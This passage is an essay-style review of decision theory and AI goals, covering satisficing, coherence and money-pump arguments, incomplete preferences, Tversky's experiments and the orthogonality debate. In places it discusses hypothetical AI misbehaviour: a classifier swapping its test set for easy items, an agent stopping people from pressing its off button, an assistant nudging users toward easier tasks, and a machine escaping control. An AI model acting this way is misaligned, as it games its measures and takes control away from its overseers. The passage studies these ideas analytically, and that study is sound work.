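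The argument works only if inspections don't reduce the agent's utility, as Bostrom acknowledges. Suppose each one reduces it by 0.001, perhaps because the agent has something else to do. The first inspection adds 0.009, which outweighs the loss, but the second would add only 0.0009, so the agent stops after one. If the loss were a hundred times smaller, the agent would make only two more inspections. A small loss can therefore prevent a great deal of obsessive checking, but harm to the people whose steel goes into the testing equipment counts only if the agent's utility function includes them.

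Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* suggests a practical use for modest goals. If training has accidentally produced an AI that wants high scores from a grader, its developers could give it high scores and would lose almost nothing by doing so. Redwood Research concedes that the proposal would not work at every level of AI ability.

### Satisficing

A designer could instead make the agent a satisficer, which settles for a good enough option as Simon's chess players do, without changing what it wants. Suppose an agent has to obtain 32 paperclips with a probability of at least 95%. It could buy a box from a shop, which works 97% of the time, build a small factory, which works 99% of the time, or seize the world's steel supply, which works 99.999% of the time. A maximiser that ignores cost seizes the steel. A satisficer may buy the box, but its rule also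 allows it to seize the steel, because all three plans meet the 95% threshold.

*Unoptimised vs antioptimised* explains that most satisficers are under little pressure to transform the world, but also face no penalty for doing so. In a safe design, extreme plans would have to score worse than modest ones. People rarely need such a penalty, because someone who needs paperclips thinks first of buying them and couldn't seize the steel to make them anyway. For a machine that could do either, the outcome depends on which plan its search happens to find first.

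Laziness has a further weakness, because a satisficing AI might find that the easiest way to finish its task was to build an AI that never stops. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, part of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to a man who hates work, who may seem harmless but might build a tireless servant to do everything for him if he had the chance. They predict that developers could train a model to act lazy, but that the laziness would not last as the model became more capable. One reason is that they think a mind that pushes towards a goal has a simpler structure than one that pushes a little, stops, and refrains from building anything that pushes harder. This is a conjecture about minds that nobody has built, and they offer no experiment to support it. Their other reason, that companies make more money from AI agents that persist, is easier to believe.

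A penalty on large effects would reverse the order of the three plans, so the agent would go to the shop. But the designer would then have to define what counts as a large effect, which is close to the difficulty Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found with protecting things nobody has listed.

### Goals about actions

All the agents discussed so far care only about how the world turns out, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require this. An outcome can include what the agent did, so a utility function can give weight to honesty or staying within the law. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, a post on LessWrong, uses this to argue that an agent can maximise utility without wanting to take over the world.

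The post gives the example of two trading programs. The first always makes the most profitable trade, legal or not. The second gets 1 point for copying that trade when it is legal, 1 point for doing nothing when it is illegal, and 0 for any other action. The second program is a perfect maximiser, yet it will never break the law for money. A chess program is restrained in a different way, because it considers only legal moves. It plays far better than any human but never tries to hack its opponent's computer.

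The post's author expects companies to prefer such agents for most work, since a program that might do anything to raise profits is a liability to its owner. But the author admits that such agents may be harder to train. A trading firm knows its profit every evening but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. One could train the ruthless program first and then a second to imitate only its acceptable choices. This would cost roughly twice as much, though, and a sufficiently capable first program might do harm before anyone could copy it.

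Participants in a thread in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* disagree more sharply about whether a highly capable system can remain restrained. One thinks brilliant research may require goal-directed thinking, but not the habit of "monomaniacally optimising the universe". Another thinks a superhuman ability to get things done must involve strong and lasting pressure on the world. The chess program supports the first view, but every obstacle it meets is on the board. A system that ran a laboratory would meet obstacles among suppliers, regulators and rival scientists, and it could overcome them only if its owners let it consider many more kinds of action.

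## Whether capable agents must become consistent maximisers

The law-abiding trading program and the paperclip maximiser have very different goals, but both maximise utility. A critic can go further and deny that a capable agent has to maximise anything. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only agents whose preferences satisfy their axioms. Those who expect capable agents to satisfy the axioms usually do so because an agent that violates them seems to throw away things it wants.

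### Money pumps

A collector prefers record A to record B, B to C, and C to A. She owns C. A dealer offers her B in exchange for C and a dollar, and she accepts because she prefers B. She then pays a dollar to swap B for A, and another to swap A for C. She now has the record she started with and is $3 poorer, and the dealer can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits her preferences, because it would have to assign A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

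This is the simplest coherence argument, an argument that an agent will accept avoidable losses if its choices cannot be described as maximising expected utility. Shah's *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* explains the general idea through dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some other strategy never does worse and is certain to do better in at least one situation. The collector's strategy is dominated because she could have refused every trade.

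Similar arguments apply to beliefs. Suppose a man thinks there is a 60% chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60% chance that it will stay dry. He will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so he has spent $1.20 and is certain to get back only $1.

According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives the most extensive version of this argument. He uses a money pump to argue for completeness, then uses completeness to argue for the other three axioms. The paper also describes how such arguments led many AI safety researchers to conclude that any sufficiently advanced system would act like a maximiser of expected utility. These researchers therefore concentrated on giving maximisers the right goal or limiting the damage they could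 do.

A collector with a good memory would notice the trick after one round and stop. This is a weak objection to the axioms, because she would then no longer be acting on one of her three preferences, which is what a defender of the axioms expects of an intelligent agent.

### Convergent rationality

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, Krueger (2019) named the further claim that AI systems drift towards this kind of rationality as they become more capable, even if nobody designed them to. He illustrates it with a program that learns to classify examples. Suppose it sorts photographs of cats and dogs, some of them too blurred for anyone to tell which animal they show. It cannot reach 100% accuracy by making better guesses, but it could by replacing the test with one that contained only cats. An agent that wanted high accuracy would do this if it had the chance. In Krueger's experience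 as a machine-learning researcher, ordinary classifiers don't. A strong version of convergent rationality predicts that they would start doing so, given enough capacity and enough pressure to improve.

Krueger suspects the strong version is wrong. He thinks imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational, but may face limits they cannot cross by improving themselves, much as someone who keeps adding one never reaches infinity. Designers can also choose to make a system short-sighted or give it a false model of the world, and he sees no general reason why more computing power would undo this.

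However, he takes seriously the possibility that the simplest way for a trained system to do a complicated task is to contain something that pursues goals. Limits on a system may also fail in unexpected ways. A commenter on his post recalled a simulated robot that had no lasting memory but stored information in the position of its arms.

Another commenter imagined an agent that is perfectly rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is prime. If this agent builds a successor, it has no reason to build in the same belief, because it thinks any intelligent machine could work out that 51 is prime. The successor will then discover that 51 is 3 × 17. The example suggests that an almost rational agent may lose its remaining flaws when it redesigns itself. But this agent already has goals and wants a successor that serves them, so the example gives no reason to think that a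 classifier would turn into an agent.

Other participants thought the pressure for AI systems to become goal-directed came from people. Humans want to cure diseases, and a system that pursues a cure is more useful to them than one that doesn't. If this is the main cause, engineers who want a different kind of system can try to build one.

One participant argued that if there is even a 1% chance that capable systems drift towards maximisation, anyone whose safety plan assumes they won't should have strong evidence for that assumption. This is good advice for an engineer, but it isn't a reason to think the drift is likely.

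### Whether any behaviour counts as maximising

Shah objects that coherence arguments don't exclude any behaviour. Since an outcome can include everything a robot does, a robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that gives 1 to every history of the world in which it twitches at each moment and 0 to all the others. Yet nobody would say that this robot pursues a goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Richard Ngo and Adam Bales have made similar points, and they note that even an "agent" that does nothing can count as a maximiser.

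The same defence works for the collector. If she values a history in which she pays $3 and ends up with the record she started with, she got what she wanted. The money pump harms her only if she cares about which records and how much money she ends up with, and not about the trades that got her there. Predicting an agent's behaviour from a coherence argument therefore requires a premise about what the agent cares about.

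Shah's critics mostly accept his logic. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls his argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argues that coherence still creates a pressure towards pursuing goals. Her research group, AI Impacts, concedes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

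Training could supply the missing premise. Suppose a company trains an AI system to run a record shop and grades it on the money in the till each evening. A system that pays to trade in circles will get poor grades, and training will correct it, even if its behaviour could be described as maximising a preference for circular histories. The grading therefore pushes the system towards consistency, but only in what the grader measures. The system might still repaint the shop from green to blue to red and back to green if repainting cost nothing.

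Some descriptions in terms of goals are also more informative than others. Someone who knows only that a chess program tries to win can predict a good deal about its play in positions nobody has seen before. The utility function for the twitching robot only lists its twitches, so it predicts nothing outside that list. Since some utility function fits any system's behaviour, it is more useful to ask how much of that behaviour a simple one would predict.

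### Incomplete preferences

The collector has too many preferences, but an agent can also have too few. Suppose a woman could emigrate to a country with more political freedom or to one with more material security, and has no preference between them. If she were indifferent, a $1,000 grant towards the move from the freer country would make her prefer that country. But she still has no preference when it offers the grant, so she is not indifferent, and her preferences violate completeness.

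She also seems vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose she starts with a place in the freer country and the $1,000 grant. Someone offers to exchange both for a place in the richer country, and she has no objection. Someone else then offers to exchange that place for one in the freer country, without the grant, and again she has no objection. She has lost $1,000 through two trades that her preferences allowed.

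The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that she can avoid this with a simple policy of never accepting an option she likes less than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the freer country with the grant, she will refuse the freer country without it and settle in the richer one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that Sami Petersen developed this reply into a formal rule of choice that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

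Gustafsson's argument relies on the principle that a choice should depend only on what is still ahead, which rules out such policies. A second woman might have a place in the richer country without ever having been offered the grant. The policy would let her accept the freer country without the grant but require the first woman to refuse, although both now have the same options. Someone who accepts the principle will think the first woman is letting a lost opportunity distort her judgement. Thornley takes no position on whether rationality requires the axioms, because he is asking whether advanced AI systems will satisfy them, and for that purpose it is enough that a system can remember what it has turned down.

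Relying on memory does make planning harder, because agents whose later choices depend on more than what is still ahead can no longer use Bellman's method of working backwards from later decisions. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, studied agents that depart from expected utility but stick to a plan, as if their earlier and later selves were cooperating. He proposed ways for them to avoid money pumps without an unmanageable amount of computation.

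Thornley's policy also doesn't prevent every kind of waste. Suppose an agent has no preference between apples and oranges in small numbers, though it prefers more of either. If a coin lands heads, the agent can have three apples or one orange, and if it lands tails, one apple or three oranges. The agent may take the orange after heads and the apple after tails without accepting something worse than it turned down. Before the toss, this gives it an even chance of one apple or one orange, when it could have had an even chance of three apples or three oranges.

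The agent can avoid this by choosing a plan before the toss and keeping to it. It will then take three apples over one orange and three oranges over one apple, as an ordinary maximiser would if it valued the fruits about equally. So an agent that wants good odds as well as protection from sure losses has a reason to act more as if its preferences were complete. Some freedom remains, since its choices fit any value for an orange between a third of an apple and three apples.

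*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) describes a different drawback. Decision theorists often represent incomplete preferences by several utility functions, and count one option as preferred when all of them rank it higher. Suppose one function gives 0.9 for each apple and 0.1 for each orange, and another does the reverse. The agent can have a basket of four apples and four oranges, or an even chance of ten apples or ten oranges. The basket scores 4 on both functions, while each prize scores 9 on one and 1 on the other, so the agent has no preference between the basket and either prize. But the gamble has an expected score of 5 on both, so the agent prefers the gamble to the basket, even though it will not prefer the prize it wins to the basket.

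This breaks a plausible rule that the paper calls Negative Dominance: an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if it prefers at least one possible prize of the first to at least one possible prize of the second. The paper proves that no agent with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes can satisfy both this rule and independence. It proposes keeping the incomplete preferences and rejecting independence, which moves the agent even further from expected utility.

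Gaps in an AI system's preferences could be useful. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a theorem by Thornley about an agent that can influence whether someone presses its off button. Under assumptions that include transitivity and backward induction, the agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button is left alone to what it expects when the button is pressed. The theorem does not show this for an agent that has no preference between the two outcomes.

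Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see a similar advantage for AI assistants. An assistant that adds up its rewards across tasks has a reason to persuade its user to set easier ones. It lacks this reason if its preferences are only about how to do the current task, because then it doesn't compare one task with another. Designers would still have to check that training preserved these gaps in its preferences, because the coin toss shows that an agent can sometimes get better results by acting as if it had no gaps.

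### What consistency costs

An agent that would benefit from consistency may still find that it takes too much effort. Bales argues that behaving like a maximiser of expected utility can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. For example, a shopkeeper with 1,000 products might want to make sure that she never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. There are about 166 million groups of three to check. She could instead make it a rule never to buy back what she has just sold, which would stop most dealers from exploiting her but leave her other inconsistencies in place.

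Competition between dealers may also protect the shopkeeper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv on how competition can shield people whose preferences violate expected utility theory. If one dealer charges her a dollar for each swap, for example, a rival can win her business by charging 50 cents, and a third by charging less.

How much an inconsistency harms an agent depends on the agent's situation as well as its preferences. A flaw that loses one cent on each trade hardly matters to a shopkeeper, but it would lose $100,000 a day for a system that made ten million trades daily. That system would have good reason to remove the flaw, especially if others were searching for it. An equally intelligent system that helped one family plan its meals would have much less reason to remove its own inconsistencies.

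Removing some inconsistencies may take an impractical amount of computation. Suppose a cook is choosing from 100 ingredients for a stew. If each ingredient improves or spoils the stew regardless of the others, the cook can make 100 separate decisions. If the flavours interact, the cook may have to compare whole stews, and there are 2¹⁰⁰ of them, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that compared a billion every second would need about 40 trillion years. Clever methods can avoid most of the comparisons in many problems of this kind. But the economist Modibo Camara showed that, if a widely believed but unproved conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient method can produce choices that satisfy the axioms for a large class of utility functions.

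According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, an agent with such a utility function can either look for good approximate answers and violate the axioms, or satisfy the axioms and stop trying to get close to the best result. A cook who gives every ingredient a fixed score is consistent, but will put anchovies and chocolate in the same pot if both score well. A cook who relies on experience will make a much better stew, even if she sometimes prefers one recipe to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. For problems like this one, the more capable agent may be the less consistent one, contrary to what convergent rationality predicts.

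Intractability is a weaker objection to the more modest claim that capable agents tend to avoid large and obvious losses. Chess programs don't play perfectly, but "trying to win" is still a good description of what they do. An opponent would have to find a program's remaining inconsistencies before exploiting them.

### Agüera y Arcas's loop argument

Agüera y Arcas thinks the behaviour of living things refutes the idea that they maximise. In his chapter for Antikythera, he imagines an ant that can die by starving, freezing, overheating or drying out. He pictures the value of the ant's situation as the height of a tent, pegged to the ground wherever the ant would die. An ant that maximised value would always walk uphill, so it would end up at a peak. It could return to where it started only if the tent were like M. C. Escher's impossible staircase, which climbs in a closed loop. But living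 things go in loops, he writes, and he concludes that people, ants, bacteria and corporations have no consistent value function that they continually optimise.

A simple animal shows what is wrong with this argument. It lives between a berry bush and a den. An hour at the bush brings its hunger down to 0 and raises its fatigue by 1, and an hour in the den brings its fatigue down to 0 and raises its hunger by 1. At the end of each hour it receives a reward of

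−(hunger² + fatigue²)

and this formula never changes. Wherever the animal goes, it neglects one of its needs, which rises to at least 1, so it loses at least 1 point every hour. By alternating between the bush and the den, it loses exactly 1. If it stayed at the bush after a good rest, it would lose 1 point in the first hour, 4 in the second and 9 in the third. The best it can do is go back and forth for ever.

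Both the animal's movements and its condition loop, since its place, hunger and fatigue return to the same values every two hours. Agüera y Arcas's argument applies to an agent that climbs a fixed landscape and can stop at the top. The animal cannot stop, because one of its needs rises whatever it does. It also maximises its total reward over time, which doesn't require each hour to be better than the last. The collector's loop is different because she pays to return to a condition she could have kept for free.

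Agüera y Arcas anticipates part of this reply. He grants that the tent changes shape as the ant burns energy, but says the theory becomes circular if the tent can change so fast that any direction counts as uphill. A defender who may add internal states without limit has the same problem. If the animal leaves the bush while still hungry, the defender can add boredom, and if it comes straight back, the defender can add regret. With enough additions, any path maximises something, and the theory explains no more than the twitching robot's utility function does.

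But with only two internal states and a fixed formula, the theory makes predictions that could turn out false. Suppose the animal loses 6 points each time it walks between the bush and the den. It should then stay two hours at a time in each place, because it would lose an average of 5.5 points an hour, compared with 7 if it moved every hour and about 6.7 if it moved every three. A researcher could also measure the animal's hunger from its blood sugar rather than its choices, and put berries in the den so that it could eat and sleep there in the same hour. If it still kept walking to the bush, the theory would be wrong.

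### Tversky's experiments

Hunger and fatigue cannot explain every circle. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that some people's preferences seemed to go round in a circle although nothing about their situation had changed. He showed them cards, each with a picture of a wheel that was partly black and a sum of money that they would win if a spinner stopped in the black part. They chose between two cards at a time. There were five cards:

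| Card | Prize | Chance of winning | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5.00 | 7/24 | $1.46 |
| B | $4.75 | 8/24 | $1.58 |
| C | $4.50 | 9/24 | $1.69 |
| D | $4.25 | 10/24 | $1.77 |
| E | $4.00 | 11/24 | $1.83 |

The black parts of neighbouring cards differ by only 15 degrees, which is hard to judge by eye, while a 25-cent difference in prize is obvious. People therefore tended to choose the larger prize, preferring A to B, B to C, C to D and D to E. But the black parts of A and E differ by 60 degrees, and people tended to prefer E to A.

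Tversky first screened 18 students and picked eight who seemed likely to choose this way. Each of the eight chose between every pair of cards 20 times, and six showed the circular pattern. Because he had picked the students for this tendency, the experiment shows that some people choose in circles but not how common this is. He found a similar pattern in a second experiment, in which people chose between imaginary college applicants described by scores for intelligence, emotional stability and social skill.

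He compared these results to buying a car. A man intends to buy the simplest model for $2,089. Power steering would raise the price to $2,167, which seems a small increase, so he agrees. He then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and other extras until the car costs $2,593. He may then decide that he would rather have the simplest car, because the extras together are not worth $504 to him, although each one seemed worth buying.

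Agüera y Arcas writes that Tversky's result exploded the foundations of utilitarianism as a description of people's behaviour. If people had such preferences, no fixed ranking of the cards could describe them, and hunger could not explain them as it could the animal's. But the same person often chose differently when the same pair came up again, so Tversky had to look at what each person chose most of the time, which leaves room for another explanation of his result.

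Suppose a woman's tastes vary. A third of the time she ranks three cards A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Her preferences are never circular, yet two-thirds of the time she chooses A over B, and she chooses B over C and C over A just as often. In 2011 the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the results were consistent with changing tastes of this kind.

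Changing tastes can't explain every pattern of choices, so this account can be tested. Any single ranking of three cards agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so the three percentages can't add up to more than 200%. If someone made each of the three choices 80% of the time, the total would be 240%, which no mixture of rankings could produce. Changing tastes also don't prevent a money pump, since a dealer who could predict the woman's moods could still sell her the same card again and again.

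If some of the circles are real, they probably come from the shortcut of ignoring small differences that are hard to judge. Someone who could estimate the chances accurately and multiply them by the prizes could rank all five cards by average winnings and would never go round in a circle. For choices this simple, greater ability probably does bring greater consistency. The car buyer could also escape his circle by adding up the bill before agreeing to anything, but he would still have to decide whether the extras were worth $504 to him.

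## Whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing

Expected utility theory takes as given which goals are worth pursuing, and so do the definitions of intelligence that AI researchers based on it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions, and infers that an advanced AI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. Critics find this hard to believe of something cleverer than a person, because people sometimes do conclude that their goals are pointless.

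### Müller and Cannon's argument

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examine a common argument that AI could wipe out humanity. It combines a prediction that superintelligent AI would escape human control with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows such an AI to have almost any final goal. A machine that nobody can control and that might want anything is clearly dangerous. Müller and Cannon think the prediction and the thesis are both true when read charitably, but that they use the word "intelligence" in different senses. Their objection has five steps:

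1. People who predict an uncontrollable superintelligence have in mind a machine that outperforms humans at nearly every kind of thinking. This is general intelligence.
2. Humans can think about which goals are worth having, so a machine with superhuman general intelligence could do so too.
3. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding effective means to a goal that the agent doesn't question.
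4. An argument is valid only if its key word means the same thing throughout.
5. So the prediction and the thesis do not add up to a valid argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity.

Using the instrumental sense throughout would not be enough for a defender, because Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence and threaten nobody. They know nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon describe this as moving to a wider frame. They compare it to the difference between a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes and may decide to lose the battle in order to win the war. If a machine can widen its frame enough to think of bribery,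 they ask why it would not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

The defender could instead use the general sense of intelligence throughout, but would then have to explain why the machine's goals stay fixed. Perhaps it cannot reflect on them, or never does, or never changes them as a result, or changes them but doesn't act on the change. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on a goal, revise it and act accordingly, so general intelligence doesn't imply any of these limits.

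Müller and Cannon posted their paper on LessWrong for criticism, in a thread called *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* ("xrisk" means existential risk, such as human extinction). One commenter pointed out that most people who worry about AI say only that a superintelligence could escape control, not that it certainly would. Müller and Cannon agreed that this might change the form of the argument. Another commenter offered AIXI-tl, a version of Hutter's AIXI with limits on its computation, as a superintelligent agent that never changes its goal. One reply was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all, so it isn't an example of an agent that reasons about its goals and keeps them. Müller and Cannon added that they make the same point in the paper.

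Müller and Cannon think a powerful machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly. They also allow that a better argument for existential risk may exist.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that instrumental and general intelligence are two different kinds. He cannot think of a mental skill that would serve no goal, so he regards all intelligence as instrumental. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would write a brilliant essay on ethics if that would get it more paperclips. He therefore agrees that a superintelligence could think about goals at least as well as people can, but he denies that this would usually lead it to change its own.

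Suppose the paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. If it expects a billion paperclips from keeping its goal and a thousand from switching, it will keep its goal. It may understand the arguments for preserving ecosystems better than any ecologist, but those arguments don't show that switching would produce more paperclips.

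Häggström answers the question about Go by distinguishing between considering a thought and accepting it. A superintelligence could consider anything a person can, but intelligence includes rejecting false claims, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. One of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list is that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games of Go won, the thought is false, and a Go machine would understand it and therefore reject it. Müller and Cannon explained on LessWrong that they meant utility in Bentham's sense, a reading Häggström's paper also covers. The machine could accept that killing everyone would reduce the world's pleasure and respond "Yes, but so what", because its goal is to win at Go.

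The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't recognise that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal must have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. No observation could count against this answer, because it treats every such change of goal as proof that the old goal wasn't final. Final goals then never change in this way by definition, much as the twitching robot maximises utility by definition. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", since his answer assumes that stable final goals are possible.

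Evidence from human life is open to the same dispute. One participant in the LessWrong thread described a man who wants chocolate, reads how much fat it contains, and changes his mind. The participant thought the man had always cared more about being thin and had wanted chocolate only as a means to something else. That may be true of the chocolate, but it is much less clear what deeper goal a monk had all along if he leaves his order after thirty years because he no longer thinks a life of prayer worthwhile. Anyone who insists that he must have had one is going beyond the evidence.

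Another participant suggested that people reason about ethics by weighing some of their desires against others. If so, a paperclip maximiser can't reason this way, because it has only one desire. A man who wants both money and his daughter's respect can come to see his well-paid job as a mistake, but he couldn't if he wanted only money. Häggström's argument therefore works better for an agent with one precise goal than for one with many vague and conflicting goals.

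### Whether recognising a reason must move an agent

Müller and Cannon agree with Häggström that a superintelligence could follow a moral argument to its conclusion, but disagree with him about whether the conclusion would change what it does. Philosophers have long argued about the same question in people. Internalists hold that someone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motive not to do it, while externalists hold that a person can make this judgement and not care. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, and Hume denied this.

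According to Häggström, moral insight would stop the paperclip maximiser only if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. Someone who gave the first claim a 50% chance, and each later claim a 50% chance if those before it were true, would give all three together only a 12.5% chance. Häggström is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it. He puts the existential risk from AI over the next century at around 10%.

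The last claim is stronger than what internalists usually hold. Many of them accept that a motive can lose to a stronger one, as when a man knows he should visit his sick aunt but goes to the match instead. A machine might likewise have some motive to spare people and a much stronger one to make paperclips. One participant in the LessWrong thread strongly believed in objective moral truths but thought an AI could know that making paperclips was wrong and carry on making them.

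Müller and Cannon consider this way of rescuing the argument for existential risk. They ask whether moral insight is possible without moral motivation, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous. But a machine without a moral motive can still have other motives, as the paperclip maximiser clearly does.

They also consider relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If relativism were true, reflection could not reveal better goals, and the orthogonality thesis would hold even for general intelligence. But they think a relativist who warned of human extinction could mean only that it is bad by his own standards, and could not discuss it with anyone whose standards differed. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he doubts that objective moral truths exist and still discusses ethics almost every day. Two parents who both want their children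 to live can discuss how to prevent extinction without first settling whether it is objectively bad.

Even if reflection changes agents' goals, it may not change them all in the same direction. Müller and Cannon describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. A commenter replied that another parent might play to win, to teach the child that the world is a hard place. Both parents have considered the purpose of the game, but they reach opposite conclusions. Another commenter imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent, and saw no reason why either should change sides. Häggström, who credits the idea to Stuart Armstrong, suggests that reflection might lead from many starting goals to a limited number of stable ones. The starting goal would still matter, but designers would have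 less freedom in choosing goals than the orthogonality thesis implies.

The true morality might not favour humans either. Bostrom considered what a superintelligence would do if pleasure were the only good and it acted on this. It would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. As a compromise, he suggested letting it have almost all of the accessible universe while people kept the Milky Way.

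Häggström answers the charge that the argument for existential risk is invalid by giving a single sense of "intelligence" in which a machine could be both uncontrollable and devoted to almost any goal. But he doesn't show that people are likely to build a machine with a goal as definite as the paperclip maximiser's.

### Sen's "Rational Fools"

In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen objected to economists who use a single ranking of outcomes to represent what is good for a person, what she chooses and what she thinks ought to happen. He wrote that someone for whom these three never differed would be "close to being a social moron".

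Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. If hearing about torture makes a woman feel ill and she acts to stop it, she acts partly from sympathy, because her own welfare depends on the victims'. If it doesn't make her feel worse off but she acts because she thinks it is wrong, she acts from commitment. An economist can easily fit sympathy into a theory of self-interest by saying that the woman helps others in order to feel better. Commitment is harder to fit in, because a committed person may knowingly choose something that leaves her worse off than another option would.

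Sen illustrated the difference with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and when he says the small one, the second replies that he has nothing to complain about. The reply is a good one if the first boy would have taken the small apple because his friend's pleasure pleased him. But his anger suggests that he would have taken it out of politeness, even though he wanted the large one.

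The usual answer to Sen is that a broad enough utility function can include commitment. Suppose a clerk discovers that her employer is committing fraud. If she keeps quiet, her welfare will be 8 out of 10. If she reports it, she will lose her job and her welfare will be 5, even counting her relief at having spoken up. She reports it. A theory in which utility means welfare wrongly predicts that she will keep quiet. But if her utility function also gives 4 points for acting honestly, reporting scores 9 and silence 8, so she is maximising utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows this, just as it allows the trading program that scores points for staying within the law.

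This answer preserves the theory of choice, but economists can no longer use it to infer from people's choices that they are better off, as they often want to. If utility includes honesty, the clerk's choice doesn't show that she is better off, and neither does anyone else's. Sen knew that one could define a person's interests so broadly that she pursues them whatever she does. His criticism applies to people who use such a definition and then treat its results as facts about welfare.

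He also proposed describing a person by two rankings: her ordinary preferences, and a second ranking of the preferences she might have. A smoker may prefer smoking to not smoking and still wish she had the opposite preference. Her ordinary ranking can't express this wish, but the second one can. This brings some judgement about ends into the formal theory, but it doesn't explain where the second ranking comes from, and a machine's second ranking could be as strange as its ordinary one.

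### Loosemore's contradiction

Some critics think a machine could discover its mistake through logic alone, without any moral insight. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) discusses a machine programmed to make people happy. It decides to connect everyone to a supply of dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to signal reward, and carries on even when its programmers protest that this isn't what they meant.

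Loosemore thinks such a machine would be too incoherent to be superintelligent. It would know that its abstract concepts are vague, that new information can overturn its beliefs, and that it has to cut its reasoning short when time runs out. Yet it would treat its conclusion about dopamine as beyond question, even when its programmers told it that its program contained an error. He calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He predicts that a machine built on it would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account. In a longer version on LessWrong, he adds that a machine capable of this blunder would have made similar ones throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

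The machine could be wrong that dopamine will produce what its program counts as happiness. Knowing that it is fallible gives it a good reason to check this, since it might otherwise fail to achieve its goal. Alternatively, the programmers could have given it the wrong goal. When they tell it so, it learns what they intended, but it has no reason to care about their intentions unless its goal already includes them. Similarly, people know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar because sugar led their ancestors to ripe fruit, but knowing this purpose doesn't make them care about it, and they go on enjoying cake.

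Yudkowsky, whom Loosemore quotes, makes the same point. The machine has no motives apart from those its program gives it, but he says critics imagine a ghost in the machine that already has decent motives, reads through the program, and refuses to follow any part that would have bad results.

The distinction also answers Loosemore's point about the machine's development. A machine that kept misjudging the strength of steel would never learn to build bridges, but one that understood steel perfectly could become an excellent engineer even if it wanted bridges for some absurd purpose.

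Loosemore's practical suggestion is better. He proposes that part of the program should compare each plan with what the programmers say they want. Yudkowsky had called a similar idea extremely good, but worried that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might rewire their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore asks why the machine would do this without first asking permission. He suspects that Yudkowsky tacitly assumes the machine puts efficiency above all its other instructions, when a designer could put it near the bottom. A machine that had to ask before doing anything drastic would leave its programmers' brains alone, but it would do so because someone had succeeded in giving it that rule. This supports designing the machine carefully, but gives no reason to expect that intelligence will correct a careless design.

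### Value choices in the definition of intelligence

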